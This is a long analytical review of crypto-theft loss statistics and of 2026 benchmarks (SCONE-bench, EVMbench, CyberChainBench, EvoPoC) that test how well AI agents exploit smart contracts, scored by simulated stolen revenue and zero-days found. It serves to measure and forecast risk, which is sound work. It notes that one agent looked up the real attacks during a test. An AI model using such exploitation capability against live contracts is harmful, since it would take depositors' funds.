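*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) studied emergency interventions, such as pausing a service or freezing an address. From 705 incidents between 2016 and 2026, Elem and Talmon selected 601 technical exploits in which an intervention could in theory have helped. These exploits caused $9.60 billion in losses, about 80% of it from fewer than 50 incidents. The paper reports that the losses follow a power law with an exponent α of about 1.33, but because statisticians use α for the exponent of either the density or the tail, and the paper does not specify which it means, the estimate is ambiguous.

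| | If 1.33 is the density exponent | If 1.33 is the tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| A loss 10 times larger is | 2.1 times rarer | 21 times rarer |
| A loss 100 times larger is | 4.6 times rarer | 457 times rarer |
| Mean | Infinite | Finite |
| Variance | Infinite | Infinite |

The concentration of losses counts heavily against the density reading as a description of large thefts. Under that reading, the tail exponent is 0.33, and the total of a large sample is on average only about 1.5 times its largest member. A $9.60 billion total would then typically include a single theft of around $6 billion, but the largest theft Elem and Talmon discuss, from the Ronin bridge, was $625 million.

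Reading 1.33 as the tail exponent also fits the data poorly. The largest 50 of 601 thefts would then make up about 54% of losses in the long run, well below the observed 80%. A power law with that exponent and the dataset's mean of $16 million would have a minimum of about $4 million, but half the incidents in Li and colleagues' data were below $1 million. An exponent of 1.33 could describe the tail above some threshold, but neither reading fits all 601 thefts.

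The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that Elem and Talmon cite as support for the power law is evidence against it. The test measures D, the largest gap between the share of losses below each size in the data and the share predicted by the fitted curve. They found a gap of 15 percentage points (D = 0.150), with p below 0.001. In the standard version of the test, a small p-value means that the data would be very unlikely if the fitted distribution were correct. With 601 losses, a gap of about 6 percentage points would be enough to reject the curve at the usual 5% level.

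It is also unclear which losses the exponent of 1.33 describes. The Legitimate Intervention Framework's website, *The Threat Landscape*, gives the same exponent for all 705 cases, including Terra. It is well established without the fit that losses are concentrated in a few thefts, but the exponent is not a reliable basis for calculating how often a multi-billion-dollar theft will happen.

Elem and Talmon treat the loss from a theft as the rate at which money leaves multiplied by the time until someone stops it. In 52 cases with verified details, small groups of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident. Committees with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and public votes took days or weeks. The attackers who robbed Drift needed about twelve minutes, so even a typical keyholder response would have come too late. An exploit that finishes in a single transaction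 leaves no time to respond. If attackers become faster, thefts that defenders would once have interrupted can grow to the full amount a contract holds.

### Fits for different DeFi services

*Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) has the most detailed fit. Bundi merged seven public lists into 1,075 incidents from February 2020 to May 2026, in which depositors lost $9.45 billion. The median loss was $0.50 million, the mean $8.79 million and the largest, from Ronin, $624 million. Bundi split the incidents into seven groups and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest losses in each. The last column of the table below uses each estimate of the shape parameter, ξ, to show how much rarer a tenfold larger loss is far out in the tail.

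| Type of service | Incidents | Losses above threshold | ξ (95% interval) | A loss 10 times larger is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 61 | 20 | 1.87 (0.58 to 3.18) | 3 times rarer |
| Other | 121 | 24 | 1.58 (0.54 to 2.63) | 4 times rarer |
| Derivatives | 71 | 25 | 1.45 (0.42 to 2.38) | 5 times rarer |
| Lending | 207 | 21 | 0.75 (−0.28 to 1.50) | 22 times rarer |
| Exchanges | 341 | 51 | 0.72 (0.18 to 1.15) | 24 times rarer |
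| Stablecoins | 52 | 21 | 0.65 (−0.39 to 1.33) | 35 times rarer |
| Yield services | 222 | 23 | 0.61 (−0.22 to 1.24) | 44 times rarer |

The estimates put bridges, derivatives and the "other" group in the infinite-mean range and the remaining four groups below it. But all seven intervals include the boundary value of 1, so the data cannot establish whether any group's mean loss is finite or infinite. The estimates also depend heavily on single thefts. When Bundi removed the largest lending loss, ξ for lending fell from 0.75 to 0.35. At the lower value, a loss ten times as large as another is about 700 times rarer, rather than 22 times.

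Bundi also compared the generalised Pareto distribution with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A lognormal always has a finite mean and variance. The lognormal did slightly better in six of the seven groups, but no group showed a statistically significant difference. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found a similar tie in other cyber losses, where a lognormal and a power law with an upper limit fitted the sizes of large hacks equally well.

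The choice of model matters most for losses larger than any in the data. For bridges, Bundi's model without an upper limit puts the loss in the worst year out of a thousand at 673 times the total value the bridges hold (TVL), which is impossible. Bundi therefore capped each loss at the largest amount held by any single service in the group, which reduced the figure to 32.5% of TVL. This result depends far more on the cap than on the record of past thefts.

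Even where the estimated mean is finite, the average annual loss is a poor guide to losses in a bad year. For Aave's main lending service, Bundi estimated an expected annual loss of about $80 million and a one-in-a-thousand-year loss of $4 billion. Aave's reserve of $360 million is more than four times the expected annual loss but only 9% of the one-in-a-thousand-year loss. The KelpDAO theft alone left Aave with bad debt of about twice the expected annual loss.

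Cyber losses elsewhere do not always have such heavy tails. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed cybercrime complaints to the French gendarmerie and concluded that the mean loss was finite, a necessary condition for insurance. The complaints came from individuals and companies in rural and suburban areas, few of whom hold as much money in one place as a blockchain bridge does.

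### Monthly losses and catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors interest, but they lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster occurs. *Multi-Trigger Crypto CAT Bonds with On-Chain Settlement* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for crypto losses. Payments to investors would depend on the largest loss in each month and on total losses since the bond was issued. The paper prices the bond using incidents from 2020 to 2023, split between Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and all other blockchains.

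In all three groups, a month's largest loss almost determined its total loss. Kendall's τ between the two, which measures agreement between rankings from −1 to 1, was between 0.87 and 0.92. Ethereum's τ of 0.88 means that in 94% of pairs of months, the month with the larger maximum also had the larger total. The average monthly maximum was 69% of the average monthly total on Ethereum and 86% on BNB Smart Chain.

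Wang and colleagues fitted a generalised extreme value distribution, a standard choice for the largest loss in a period, to the logarithms of the losses, so their shape parameters are not comparable with Bundi's. For Ethereum, the best fit had no trend over time and a negative shape parameter, which implies a maximum possible loss of about $810 million, based on their estimates. The Bybit theft, which was in ether, was almost twice as large.

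The method still has some use, but its estimate of the largest Ethereum theft to expect is too uncertain to give an investor or a forecaster much guidance. The estimate rests on 41 months of data, and a shape parameter at the edge of its margin of error would raise the maximum from $810 million to about $10 billion.

### Consequences for forecasts

Bundi's data contain about 170 incidents and $1.5 billion in losses per year. One theft the size of Ronin's adds less than 1% to the number of incidents in an average year, but about 42% to the losses. Forecasting the annual total therefore largely means forecasting whether one or two very large thefts will happen. In 2026, for example, the Binance theft made up almost three-quarters of PeckShield's total through October.

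Losses are just as concentrated in records that include centralised exchanges. The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses* (2026) reports Immunefi's findings that the average theft in 2024 and 2025 cost about $25 million and that five thefts made up 62% of the money stolen. Centralised exchanges suffered only 20 of the 191 thefts but 54.6% of the losses, according to Immunefi's *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs*.

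If AI agents doubled the number of thefts below Bundi's median of $0.50 million, there would be about 85 more thefts in a year, a 50% rise. Losses would grow by less than $43 million, under 3% of the annual total. The median would fall because all the new thefts would be below it, but a researcher who followed only total losses would probably miss the change.

The number of thefts is steadier than the total amount stolen, but thefts tend to cluster. In Bundi's data, the variance of the monthly count is about 3.3 times its mean, whereas the two would be equal if thefts were independent and arrived at a constant rate. If that clustering persists and the months are otherwise independent, the count would have to rise by about 43% from one year to the next to be distinguishable from chance at the usual threshold of two standard errors. Without clustering, a rise of about 23% would be enough.

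The median is also steadier than the total, but it depends on how many small thefts whoever compiles the data finds. It was already falling before capable agents were widespread. A table by the security company DeepStrike gives Immunefi's median for DeFi thefts as $6 million in 2022 and $1.5 million in 2025. A lower median after a new AI model's release is therefore evidence of an effect only if the median has fallen faster than the earlier trend.

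None of these four crypto studies isolates code exploits. Bundi's largest category, for example, combines contract flaws with stolen credentials. This is a problem for estimating the risk of large thefts from the frequency of small ones. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) attempts such an estimate for cyber insurance by assuming that small claims and catastrophes follow the same power law, but notes that published data contain too few catastrophes to test this properly. The assumption looks weaker in crypto, where most thefts are code exploits but most of the money is lost to key compromises. An increase in small code exploits would therefore be little evidence that another theft like the one at Bybit had become more likely.

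### When attackers' tools change

The simplest frequency-severity models assume that past and future thefts come from the same distribution. Bundi made this assumption for 2020 to 2026, but acknowledged that incidents had become less frequent since an early wave of insider frauds and that losses had shifted towards larger, more concentrated targets.

A model can include a trend, but past trends have been inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2023, typical monthly maxima rose on BNB Smart Chain and fell on the group of smaller blockchains. In the 2019 study of data breaches, the largest hacks grew over time, while other kinds of breach showed no clear trend. A smooth trend also assumes that change continues at its earlier pace, but the release of a much more capable agent could cause a sudden jump.

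Better tools could change several parts of the model at once. Cheaper attacks would raise the number of thefts and might make small contracts worth robbing, which would also change the distribution of sizes. The old estimate of ξ would still describe thefts by people who had time to attack only a few targets. Defenders could use the same tools to prevent thefts, so it is uncertain whether the number of thefts would rise or fall overall.

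Thefts could also become more closely linked. Many DeFi services reuse one another's code, and an agent that finds a flaw in one could quickly check the others. Li and colleagues tried to allow for such links, but attackers hit more than one of the eight services they studied in only one month, so they had to base the correlations on a private company's ratings of how similar the services were. If agents made simultaneous thefts common, the number of thefts would vary more from month to month. A model that estimated this variation from past thefts would understate how much total losses could vary, even if thefts were no larger or smaller than before.

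A researcher could refit the statistical model after the tools change, but large thefts are too rare for this to work quickly. Bundi's estimate for lending services uses 21 losses above the threshold from more than six years of data. At that rate, it would take about six years after a new AI model's release to collect another 21.

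## SCONE-bench: testing agents and scoring them in dollars

Researchers can test a new AI model within days of its release, but they need years to collect data on enough large thefts to refit a statistical model. One such test, SCONE-bench (Smart CONtracts Exploitation benchmark), scores agents by their simulated revenue. Anthropic published the first results in December 2025, and an update followed in May 2026. Ten AI models together solved about half of the test in the first study, and one model solved all of a newer, much smaller version in the update.

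### How the test works

Xiao and colleagues took 405 smart contracts from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of past exploits. Thieves had exploited all of them between 2020 and 2025 on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base blockchains. To exclude cases involving stolen keys or social engineering, the researchers had three language models judge each case and people settle disagreements between the models.

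For each contract, the agent worked on a private copy of the blockchain and received the contract's source code and information about the funds at stake. It had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that used it to take money. To succeed, the agent had to finish with at least 0.1 ether or BNB (the blockchain's own coin) more than it started with, which ruled out trivial trading gains. The researchers converted the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and only the best counted.

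Because the score is in ether or BNB, the agent has to sell any other tokens it takes, and selling them lowers the price it gets. Simulated revenue is therefore closer to what a thief would receive than are the market values in most loss records. But the agent also starts with one million coins, which are worth billions of dollars if they are ether. Few thieves have that much money, although flash loans could supply part of it.

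Allowing eight attempts seems reasonable, because a real attacker could also rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain until an exploit worked. Xiao and colleagues found that the extra attempts helped the best models less than they had helped the best models of a year earlier.

### Dollars and success rates

Security benchmarks usually report the share of tasks that a model completes. Xiao and colleagues preferred dollars because attackers care about how much they can take, and because policymakers and the public can learn more about the risk from a sum of money than from a success rate. A success rate also doesn't show how much of the available money an agent takes. On a contract called FPC, for example, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw more widely, but a success rate would count each result as one solved contract.

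A few contracts dominate the total dollar score, a disadvantage the researchers acknowledge. A high score also does not mean that a model solved hard problems, because revenue barely correlates with code complexity (−0.02 to −0.10 among 48 exploits from 2025). A model can therefore score higher by exploiting one simple contract that holds a lot of money than by exploiting ten difficult ones that hold little.

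Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, including SCONE-bench, into one index. For SCONE-bench, it uses the share of contracts that each model exploited rather than simulated revenue. In the earlier formula for expected loss, this share is an estimate of p, the chance of success, for the contracts in the test, while simulated revenue per contract is an estimate of p × V.

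### Results on past exploits

| Contracts | Models | Solved | Simulated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 405 | Ten models together | 207 (51.1%) | $550.1 million |
| 34 that thieves exploited after March 1, 2025 | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together | 19 (55.9%) | $4.6 million |
| 20 that thieves exploited after June 1, 2025 | Opus 4.5 alone | 13 (65%) | $3.7 million |

The result for all 405 contracts may be partly due to contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data. DefiHackLabs publishes a working exploit for every contract in its collection, so a model could have seen the solution. The researchers therefore separately scored the contracts that thieves exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data end. Less than 1% of the $550.1 million came from these contracts.

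The models solved about 188 of the 371 older contracts (51%) and 56% of the newer ones. If they had relied mainly on remembered answers, they should have done better on the older contracts. This suggests that memory does not explain most of the successes, but it cannot rule out contamination, because the newer contracts may have been easier.

The researchers corrected the result for Opus 4.5 soon after publication. In the original version, which Gizmodo reported, Opus 4.5 had a knowledge cutoff of March 2025 and solved half of the 34 contracts for about $4.5 million. By December 11, when the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted the study in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the researchers had moved the cutoff to June, which left only 20 contracts for this model. Its revenue fell to $3.7 million, but its success rate rose to 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 85%.

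Xiao and colleagues conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. This holds for the number of exploits in their sample, but the agents took much less than half of the money. FPC and another contract, WebKeyDAO, supplied 92% of the agents' $4.6 million in revenue. The dataset also includes the theft of $9.6 million from Resupply, a lending service, in June 2025. That is more than twice the revenue from all 19 solved contracts, so the agents must have failed to exploit Resupply or taken only a small part of its funds. The $4.6 million is also less than 2% of the $263 million in losses from code exploits that Hacken counted in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

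### The doubling time of 1.3 months

Xiao and colleagues plotted each model's revenue against its release date, using only contracts from after the knowledge cutoffs. Over the previous year, revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months. A constant doubling time means exponential growth:

R(t) = R₀ × 2^(t/d)

where R₀ is the revenue at the start, t is the time in months and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and its slope gives d. If d is 1.3 months, revenue grows about 600-fold in a year. The researchers report growth from $5,000 to $4.6 million in about a year, or 920-fold, which is broadly consistent with the line.

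The share of contracts solved rose about 28-fold over the year, from 2% to 56%, so revenue per solved contract must have risen about 33-fold. The success rate cannot double again without passing 100%. Revenue per contract rose largely because later models solved FPC and WebKeyDAO, and those first-time solves cannot be repeated. Xiao and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually.

The chart shows a 90% confidence band around the line. The researchers calculated the band by bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples of the models, with some models repeated and others left out, and fitting a new line to each sample. The band shows how much the trend depends on which models they tested. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of contracts, because every sample uses scores from the same contracts.

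The uncertainty from the contracts is probably larger. Since Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from FPC, WebKeyDAO must account for about $0.7 million and the other 17 solved contracts for about $370,000 in total. Resampling the 34 contracts instead of the models would have left FPC out of about 36% of the samples. FPC makes up an even larger share of Opus 4.5's corrected score, about 95% of the $3.7 million.

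Without FPC and WebKeyDAO, growth would still have been fast. If the $5,000 at the start of the year came from other contracts, revenue from the remaining 17 rose 74-fold over the year, compared with 920-fold for all 19. These figures imply rough doubling times of about 1.9 and 1.2 months, respectively. The data are good evidence that the agents improved quickly, but they do not determine the doubling time to within a few weeks.

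### The sweep of 2,849 contracts

The main benchmark cannot show whether theft by an agent would be profitable, because the researchers already knew that every contract in it had a flaw. An attacker would also have to pay to search contracts that have no flaw. To estimate profit, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on private copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. These were a small part of the 9.4 million contracts that developers had deployed on BNB Smart Chain in the preceding six months. The copies reproduced the blockchain as of October 3, 2025, and each agent had one attempt per contract.

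Both agents found two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers), worth a combined $3,694 in simulated revenue. The researchers reported the cost only for GPT-5, the cheaper of the two models.

| GPT-5 | Total | Per contract tested | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Model costs | $3,476 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Net | $218 | $0.08 | $109 |

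The net gain was 6% of the model costs, before labor costs for developing and running the agent. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible.

Two finds are too few to show that such a search would usually make money. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, less than the cost of the sweep, so GPT-5 would have lost money if it had missed either one. If finds are rare and independent, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run average is 0.24 to 7.2 per sweep of this size, so the true cost per flaw could be anywhere from about $480 to about $14,000. The value of a typical flaw is just as uncertain, because the estimate rests on the same two cases.

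Timing also had a large effect. The contract with the larger flaw had more money at stake in June 2025, when an exploit could have earned nearly $19,000. With that amount and everything else unchanged, the same agent would have netted about $16,700 from the sweep, 77 times what it actually did.

Other people soon found both flaws. Four days after the agent discovered the smaller one, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The researchers were working with SEAL, a group of security volunteers, to rescue the funds exposed by the larger flaw when an anonymous outsider recovered them and returned them to their owners. A theft by an agent would therefore have added to the victims' losses only if it had used the larger flaw.

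#### Falling costs

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall. Customers pay for each token, the unit of text that models process. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70.2%, so the same budget would pay for about 3.4 times as many successes. The caption of the study's chart gives a slightly smaller fall, 65.8% in just under six months, or an average of 22% per generation. The 22% appears to be the total divided by three. With compounding, the average is about 30%.

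These figures cover successful attempts on contracts known to have a flaw, while most of the sweep's cost came from attempts that found nothing. It isn't clear that unsuccessful attempts became cheaper at the same rate. If they did, a 70.2% fall would reduce the cost of the sweep to about $1,040. The net gain per flaw would rise about twelvefold, from $109 to about $1,330, because the sweep's revenue only slightly exceeded its original cost.

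### The May 2026 update

Cheng and colleagues ran a new version of the benchmark with 12 exploits from after January 1, 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the comparison. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, solved all 12 and took about $35 million. The next-best model took about $15 million less. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve the Makina contract within eight attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to solve the Truebit contract.

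The update's $35 million is not comparable with the first study's $4.6 million. The average solved contract yielded about $2.9 million in the update and about $240,000 in the first study, a twelvefold difference that comes partly from how much money the contracts held. Comparing models within the update is more reliable because they all attempted the same 12 contracts.

Solving 12 out of 12 still leaves some doubt about the underlying success rate. A model with a 78% chance of solving each contract would solve all 12 about one time in twenty.

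Cheng and colleagues found a doubling time of 0.7 months for the models since Opus 4.5. This estimate covers only a few models and less than five months, from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to that of Mythos Preview in April 2026. For the models before Opus 4.5, they give a doubling time of 1.1 months and attribute it to the original study, which gives 1.3. They do not explain the difference. Their chart covers only Anthropic's models, whereas the original study also tested models from other companies, so they may have fitted a new line to different data.

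Because growth compounds, small differences in doubling time become large differences over a year. A doubling time of 1.3 months means about 600-fold growth in a year, 1.1 months means about 1,900-fold, and 0.7 months means about 145,000-fold. At the fastest rate, $35 million would become about $5 trillion within a year, far more than all DeFi contracts hold.

Cheng and colleagues noted that the expected plateau had not yet appeared. But on these 12 contracts it must be close, since later models can at best match Mythos Preview's success rate and take somewhat more money from each contract. The trend would then flatten even if models kept improving. To measure further progress, researchers need contracts that thieves have exploited since the newest model's knowledge cutoff, and only a few large ones may appear in a given month.

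The change of contracts also affects Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview a score of 100% on SCONE-bench because it solved all 12 contracts in the update, but took most other models' scores from the original 405. Some of the apparent jump may therefore come from comparing different contracts. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend across all its benchmarks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. SCONE-bench was one of several benchmarks that contributed heavily to that estimate.

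Xiao and colleagues released the benchmark's contracts publicly, and Cheng and colleagues released the software for running the updated test. Xiao and colleagues argued that attackers already had strong financial reasons to build such tools, and that developers could use the agent to check their own contracts before deploying them. Publication also lets outsiders repeat the tests, but models trained after the release may have seen the contracts, which is another reason researchers need new ones.

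### Models since Mythos Preview

Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the evidence about their hacking ability comes mainly from other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a June report on the model's abilities and risks, lists four cyber benchmarks and an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, but not SCONE-bench. Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks overall.

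Such a modest gain is only weak evidence that revenue stopped doubling every 0.7 months. At that rate, revenue would have grown almost eightfold in the roughly two months between the releases of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. But most of the other tests measure how many tasks a model completes or how far it gets, and a small rise in such a score could still mean a large rise in revenue if the additional successes were on valuable contracts.

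In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvements in coding and reasoning for those two models, which followed in November. The trend from the May update predates all of these models. It also excludes OpenAI's models, so it doesn't directly estimate results for the GPT-6 family.

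### The "lower bound" claim

Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a "concrete lower bound" on the economic harm that the models' abilities could enable. This is reasonable as a statement about what the agents can do, because they took that much from the copied contracts. A better-designed agent, more time, or contracts with flaws that nobody has found yet could raise the total.

Excluding key compromises also makes the figure a lower bound, because an agent that could steal credentials as well as exploit code could take at least as much. But key compromises account for most of the money stolen in crypto, so the figure could be far below the total harm an agent could do, and too low to be of much use in a forecast.

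Real losses could be lower than the $4.6 million of simulated revenue. The benchmark includes only contracts that thieves had already exploited. Someone using an agent for theft would not know in advance which contracts were exploitable, and would have to search through many that yield nothing. In the sweep, the agents found a profitable flaw in only about one contract in 1,400. The test also has no rival attackers, and nobody pauses the service or freezes the stolen funds.

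Thieves robbed all of these contracts anyway, so even if agents had taken the $4.6 million first, AI might have added almost nothing to total losses. Expected losses also depend on how many people would attempt such thefts, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Elsewhere, Xiao and colleagues describe the $3.7 million for Opus 4.5 more carefully, as an estimate of what such agents could have stolen if someone had pointed them at these contracts during 2025. The phrase "lower bound" omits that condition. The estimate is still hypothetical, because Opus 4.5 did not come out until November, months after the real theft from FPC.

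The researchers also call the result a lower bound on the economic impact of the models' broader hacking abilities, since attacks on other software require many of the same skills. This follows if the narrower claim is correct, because harm across all software includes harm to smart contracts. But the result doesn't show how much greater the wider harm would be. In commenting on the study, Schneier repeated his long-held view that smart contracts are a bad idea because having people in the process is a security feature. A bank employee may notice a suspicious payment and stop it, so the same technical skill could lead to a smaller loss at a bank than on a blockchain.

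## Other controlled tests and why their results differ

Researchers published several other tests of AI agents on smart contracts in 2026, and the best exploitation scores range from zero to 97%. Differences between AI models explain only part of this range. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 58% on one set of contracts, 37% on another and zero on a third.

### EVMbench

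OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. The benchmark uses 120 flaws from 40 security audits, mostly public contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks.

- For detection, an agent reviews a project's code and writes a report. Another AI model then checks how many of the human auditors' findings the report contains.
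- For patching, the agent changes the code to remove a flaw without breaking the software's normal functions.
- For exploitation, the agent tries to take the funds from contracts running on a private blockchain.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that, at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest detection score, 45.6%, while GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 41.5% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a curated subset. OpenAI's page now gives slightly different figures, with 117 flaws and a top exploitation score of 71.0%. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%.

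The exploitation score is higher than the detection score, even though an agent has to find a flaw before it can exploit it. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the exploitation task uses only 24 of the flaws. OpenAI also found that agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one flaw, which lowers a detection score but doesn't necessarily prevent a theft.

EVMbench concludes that the main obstacle for agents was finding flaws, not exploiting them. Its experiment with hints only partly supports this. Telling GPT-5.2 which mechanism was broken raised the model's exploitation score from 62.5% to 76.4%, closing a little over a third of the gap to a perfect score. The score reached 95.8% only after hints about the grading were also added.

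OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, criticised the benchmark in March. Most of the flaws date from 2024 and 2025, and the models' knowledge cutoffs are May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both had probably seen some of the public audit reports in training. OpenZeppelin also reviewed some of the newest flaws and judged that at least four could not be exploited. Removing four of the 120 flaws would change the top detection score by less than two percentage points, but the firm reviewed only part of the dataset.

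Detection scores have risen since. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found 65.8% of EVMbench's 120 flaws and Opus 4.8 found 51.7%. When given a library of 83 sets of audit instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80.8%, and two repeat runs gave similar results. Contamination is harder to rule out for these models because the benchmark was already public when they were released.

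The repeat runs also show how unstable dollar scores can be. Without the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 78 or 79 flaws in each of three runs, but the value of those flaws, measured by the rewards auditors had earned for them, ranged from 50% to 64% of the total.

### The March 2026 re-evaluation

Researchers at Zhejiang University and the security company BlockSec repeated EVMbench's detection and exploitation tasks between February 28 and March 8, 2026. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* covers 26 configurations, each combining a model, its settings and a scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). Opus 4.6 again had the highest detection score, at 47.5%.

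Exploitation scores, however, were much lower than at launch. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed it, compared with 72.2% at launch. GPT-5.2 scored at most 37.5%, compared with 62.5%. Eight runs all fell at least 22 points short, which is unlikely to be chance, so something in the set-up probably made exploitation harder. One possible cause is OpenRouter, the intermediary the researchers used to access every model. They acknowledge that such services do not always supply the model they advertise, and that time limits may have cut some runs short.

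The researchers then tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release, which ruled out contamination. Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade for it (65%). To test exploitation, they gave each of five models up to six hours per theft to attack a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack. The agents received no hints, and an attempt counted as a success only if it made a net profit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded.

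The researchers say this contradicts the view that finding flaws is the main obstacle. The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan, and some gave up after repeated failures.

All five models attempted the same 22 thefts, so the result is weaker evidence than 110 independent failures would be. Counting each theft once gives a 95% upper limit of about 13% on the share of similar thefts that at least one of the models could have carried out in this set-up.

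### Tests on older thefts

Huang and colleagues released CyberChainBench in June 2026. They built it from 541 thefts in DefiHackLabs, which was also the source for SCONE-bench, and tested exploitation on 200 of them. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored 43.7% and earned $57.4 million in simulated revenue, at an average cost of $2.39 per case.

The 43.7% is the average, across all cases, of the agent's profit divided by the real thief's, with any ratio above 1 counted as 1. It is not the share of contracts that the agent exploited. This method stops a few large contracts from dominating the score. GPT-5.4 scored 43.3%, almost the same as GPT-5.5, but took only $25.3 million.

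The total model cost for the 200 cases was about $478, so GPT-5.5 took about $120,000 for every dollar spent. In the SCONE-bench sweep of contracts with no known flaws, GPT-5 took $1.06 per dollar. Much of the gap comes from the design of CyberChainBench. Every contract had a known flaw, and the researchers told the agent the flaw's type and which function contained it so that they could measure exploitation separately from detection. A thief who had to search for targets could not expect a similar return.

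*EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate. Its system gives a model structured knowledge about past flaws and attacks. It reproduced 85 of 88 past thefts (96.6%) and took $116.2 million, but one case made up 55% of that amount. The 85 successes combine the results of several models, and the best single model reproduced 79.

In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, a study for the venture capital investor a16z crypto, Park and Gleason tested GPT-5.4 on 20 thefts in which attackers had manipulated prices. The agent succeeded in 10 cases, but it had looked up the real attacks. After the researchers cut off access to that information, it succeeded in only two. Guidance that they wrote from the same 20 attacks raised the number to 14.

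### Differences in design

The table compares the exploitation tests. The SCONE-bench row describes the May 2026 update, with details of the set-up from the first study.

| Test | Source of flaws | Contamination control | Help given | Attempts | Success criterion | Models and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | 24 flaws, mostly from audit contests | No web access, but most flaws predate the models | None in the main test | One run | Share of target funds taken | Up to GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
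| Re-evaluation | 22 real thefts | All thefts after the models' release | None | Mostly one run of up to six hours | Net profit | Five models, including Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
| SCONE-bench | 12 real thefts | All thefts after the latest knowledge cutoff | Source code and information about funds | Best of eight, 60 minutes each | Profit of at least 0.1 ether or BNB | Up to Mythos Preview, May 2026 |
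| CyberChainBench | 200 real thefts | Separate scores for thefts from 2025 onwards | Type of flaw and function | Best result within 30 minutes | Profit relative to the real thief's | Up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, June 2026 |
| EvoPoC | 88 real thefts | Test cases kept out of the supplied knowledge, but not out of the models' training data | Structured knowledge of past attacks | Up to five rounds | Profitable reproduction of the theft | Up to GPT-5.2, 2026 |
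| a16z crypto | 20 real price manipulations | No check on training data; later blockchain records blocked after the first run | None, then guidance from the real attacks | Not stated | Profit above $100 | GPT-5.4, 2026 |

#### Contamination

Contamination seems to affect detection more than exploitation. In CyberChainBench, detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower for thefts from 2025 onwards than for earlier ones, but exploitation scores were only 2 to 6 points lower. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can identify a flaw from a description it saw in training, but still has to write a working program to exploit it.

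Huang and colleagues state that thefts from 2025 onwards postdate every model's knowledge cutoff. This is hard to reconcile with the cutoffs OpenZeppelin gives for two of the models they tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some thefts in the later group may therefore have been in the training data, and the real effect of contamination could be larger. However, SCONE-bench's first study found no drop in success on contracts from after the models' cutoffs.

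The re-evaluation also gives little sign that contamination inflated EVMbench's detection scores. Opus 4.6 detected a larger share of flaws in the new thefts (65%) than in the old audits (47.5%). The comparison is imperfect because each theft involved a single flaw, while many audited projects had several.

#### Access to the answers during a test

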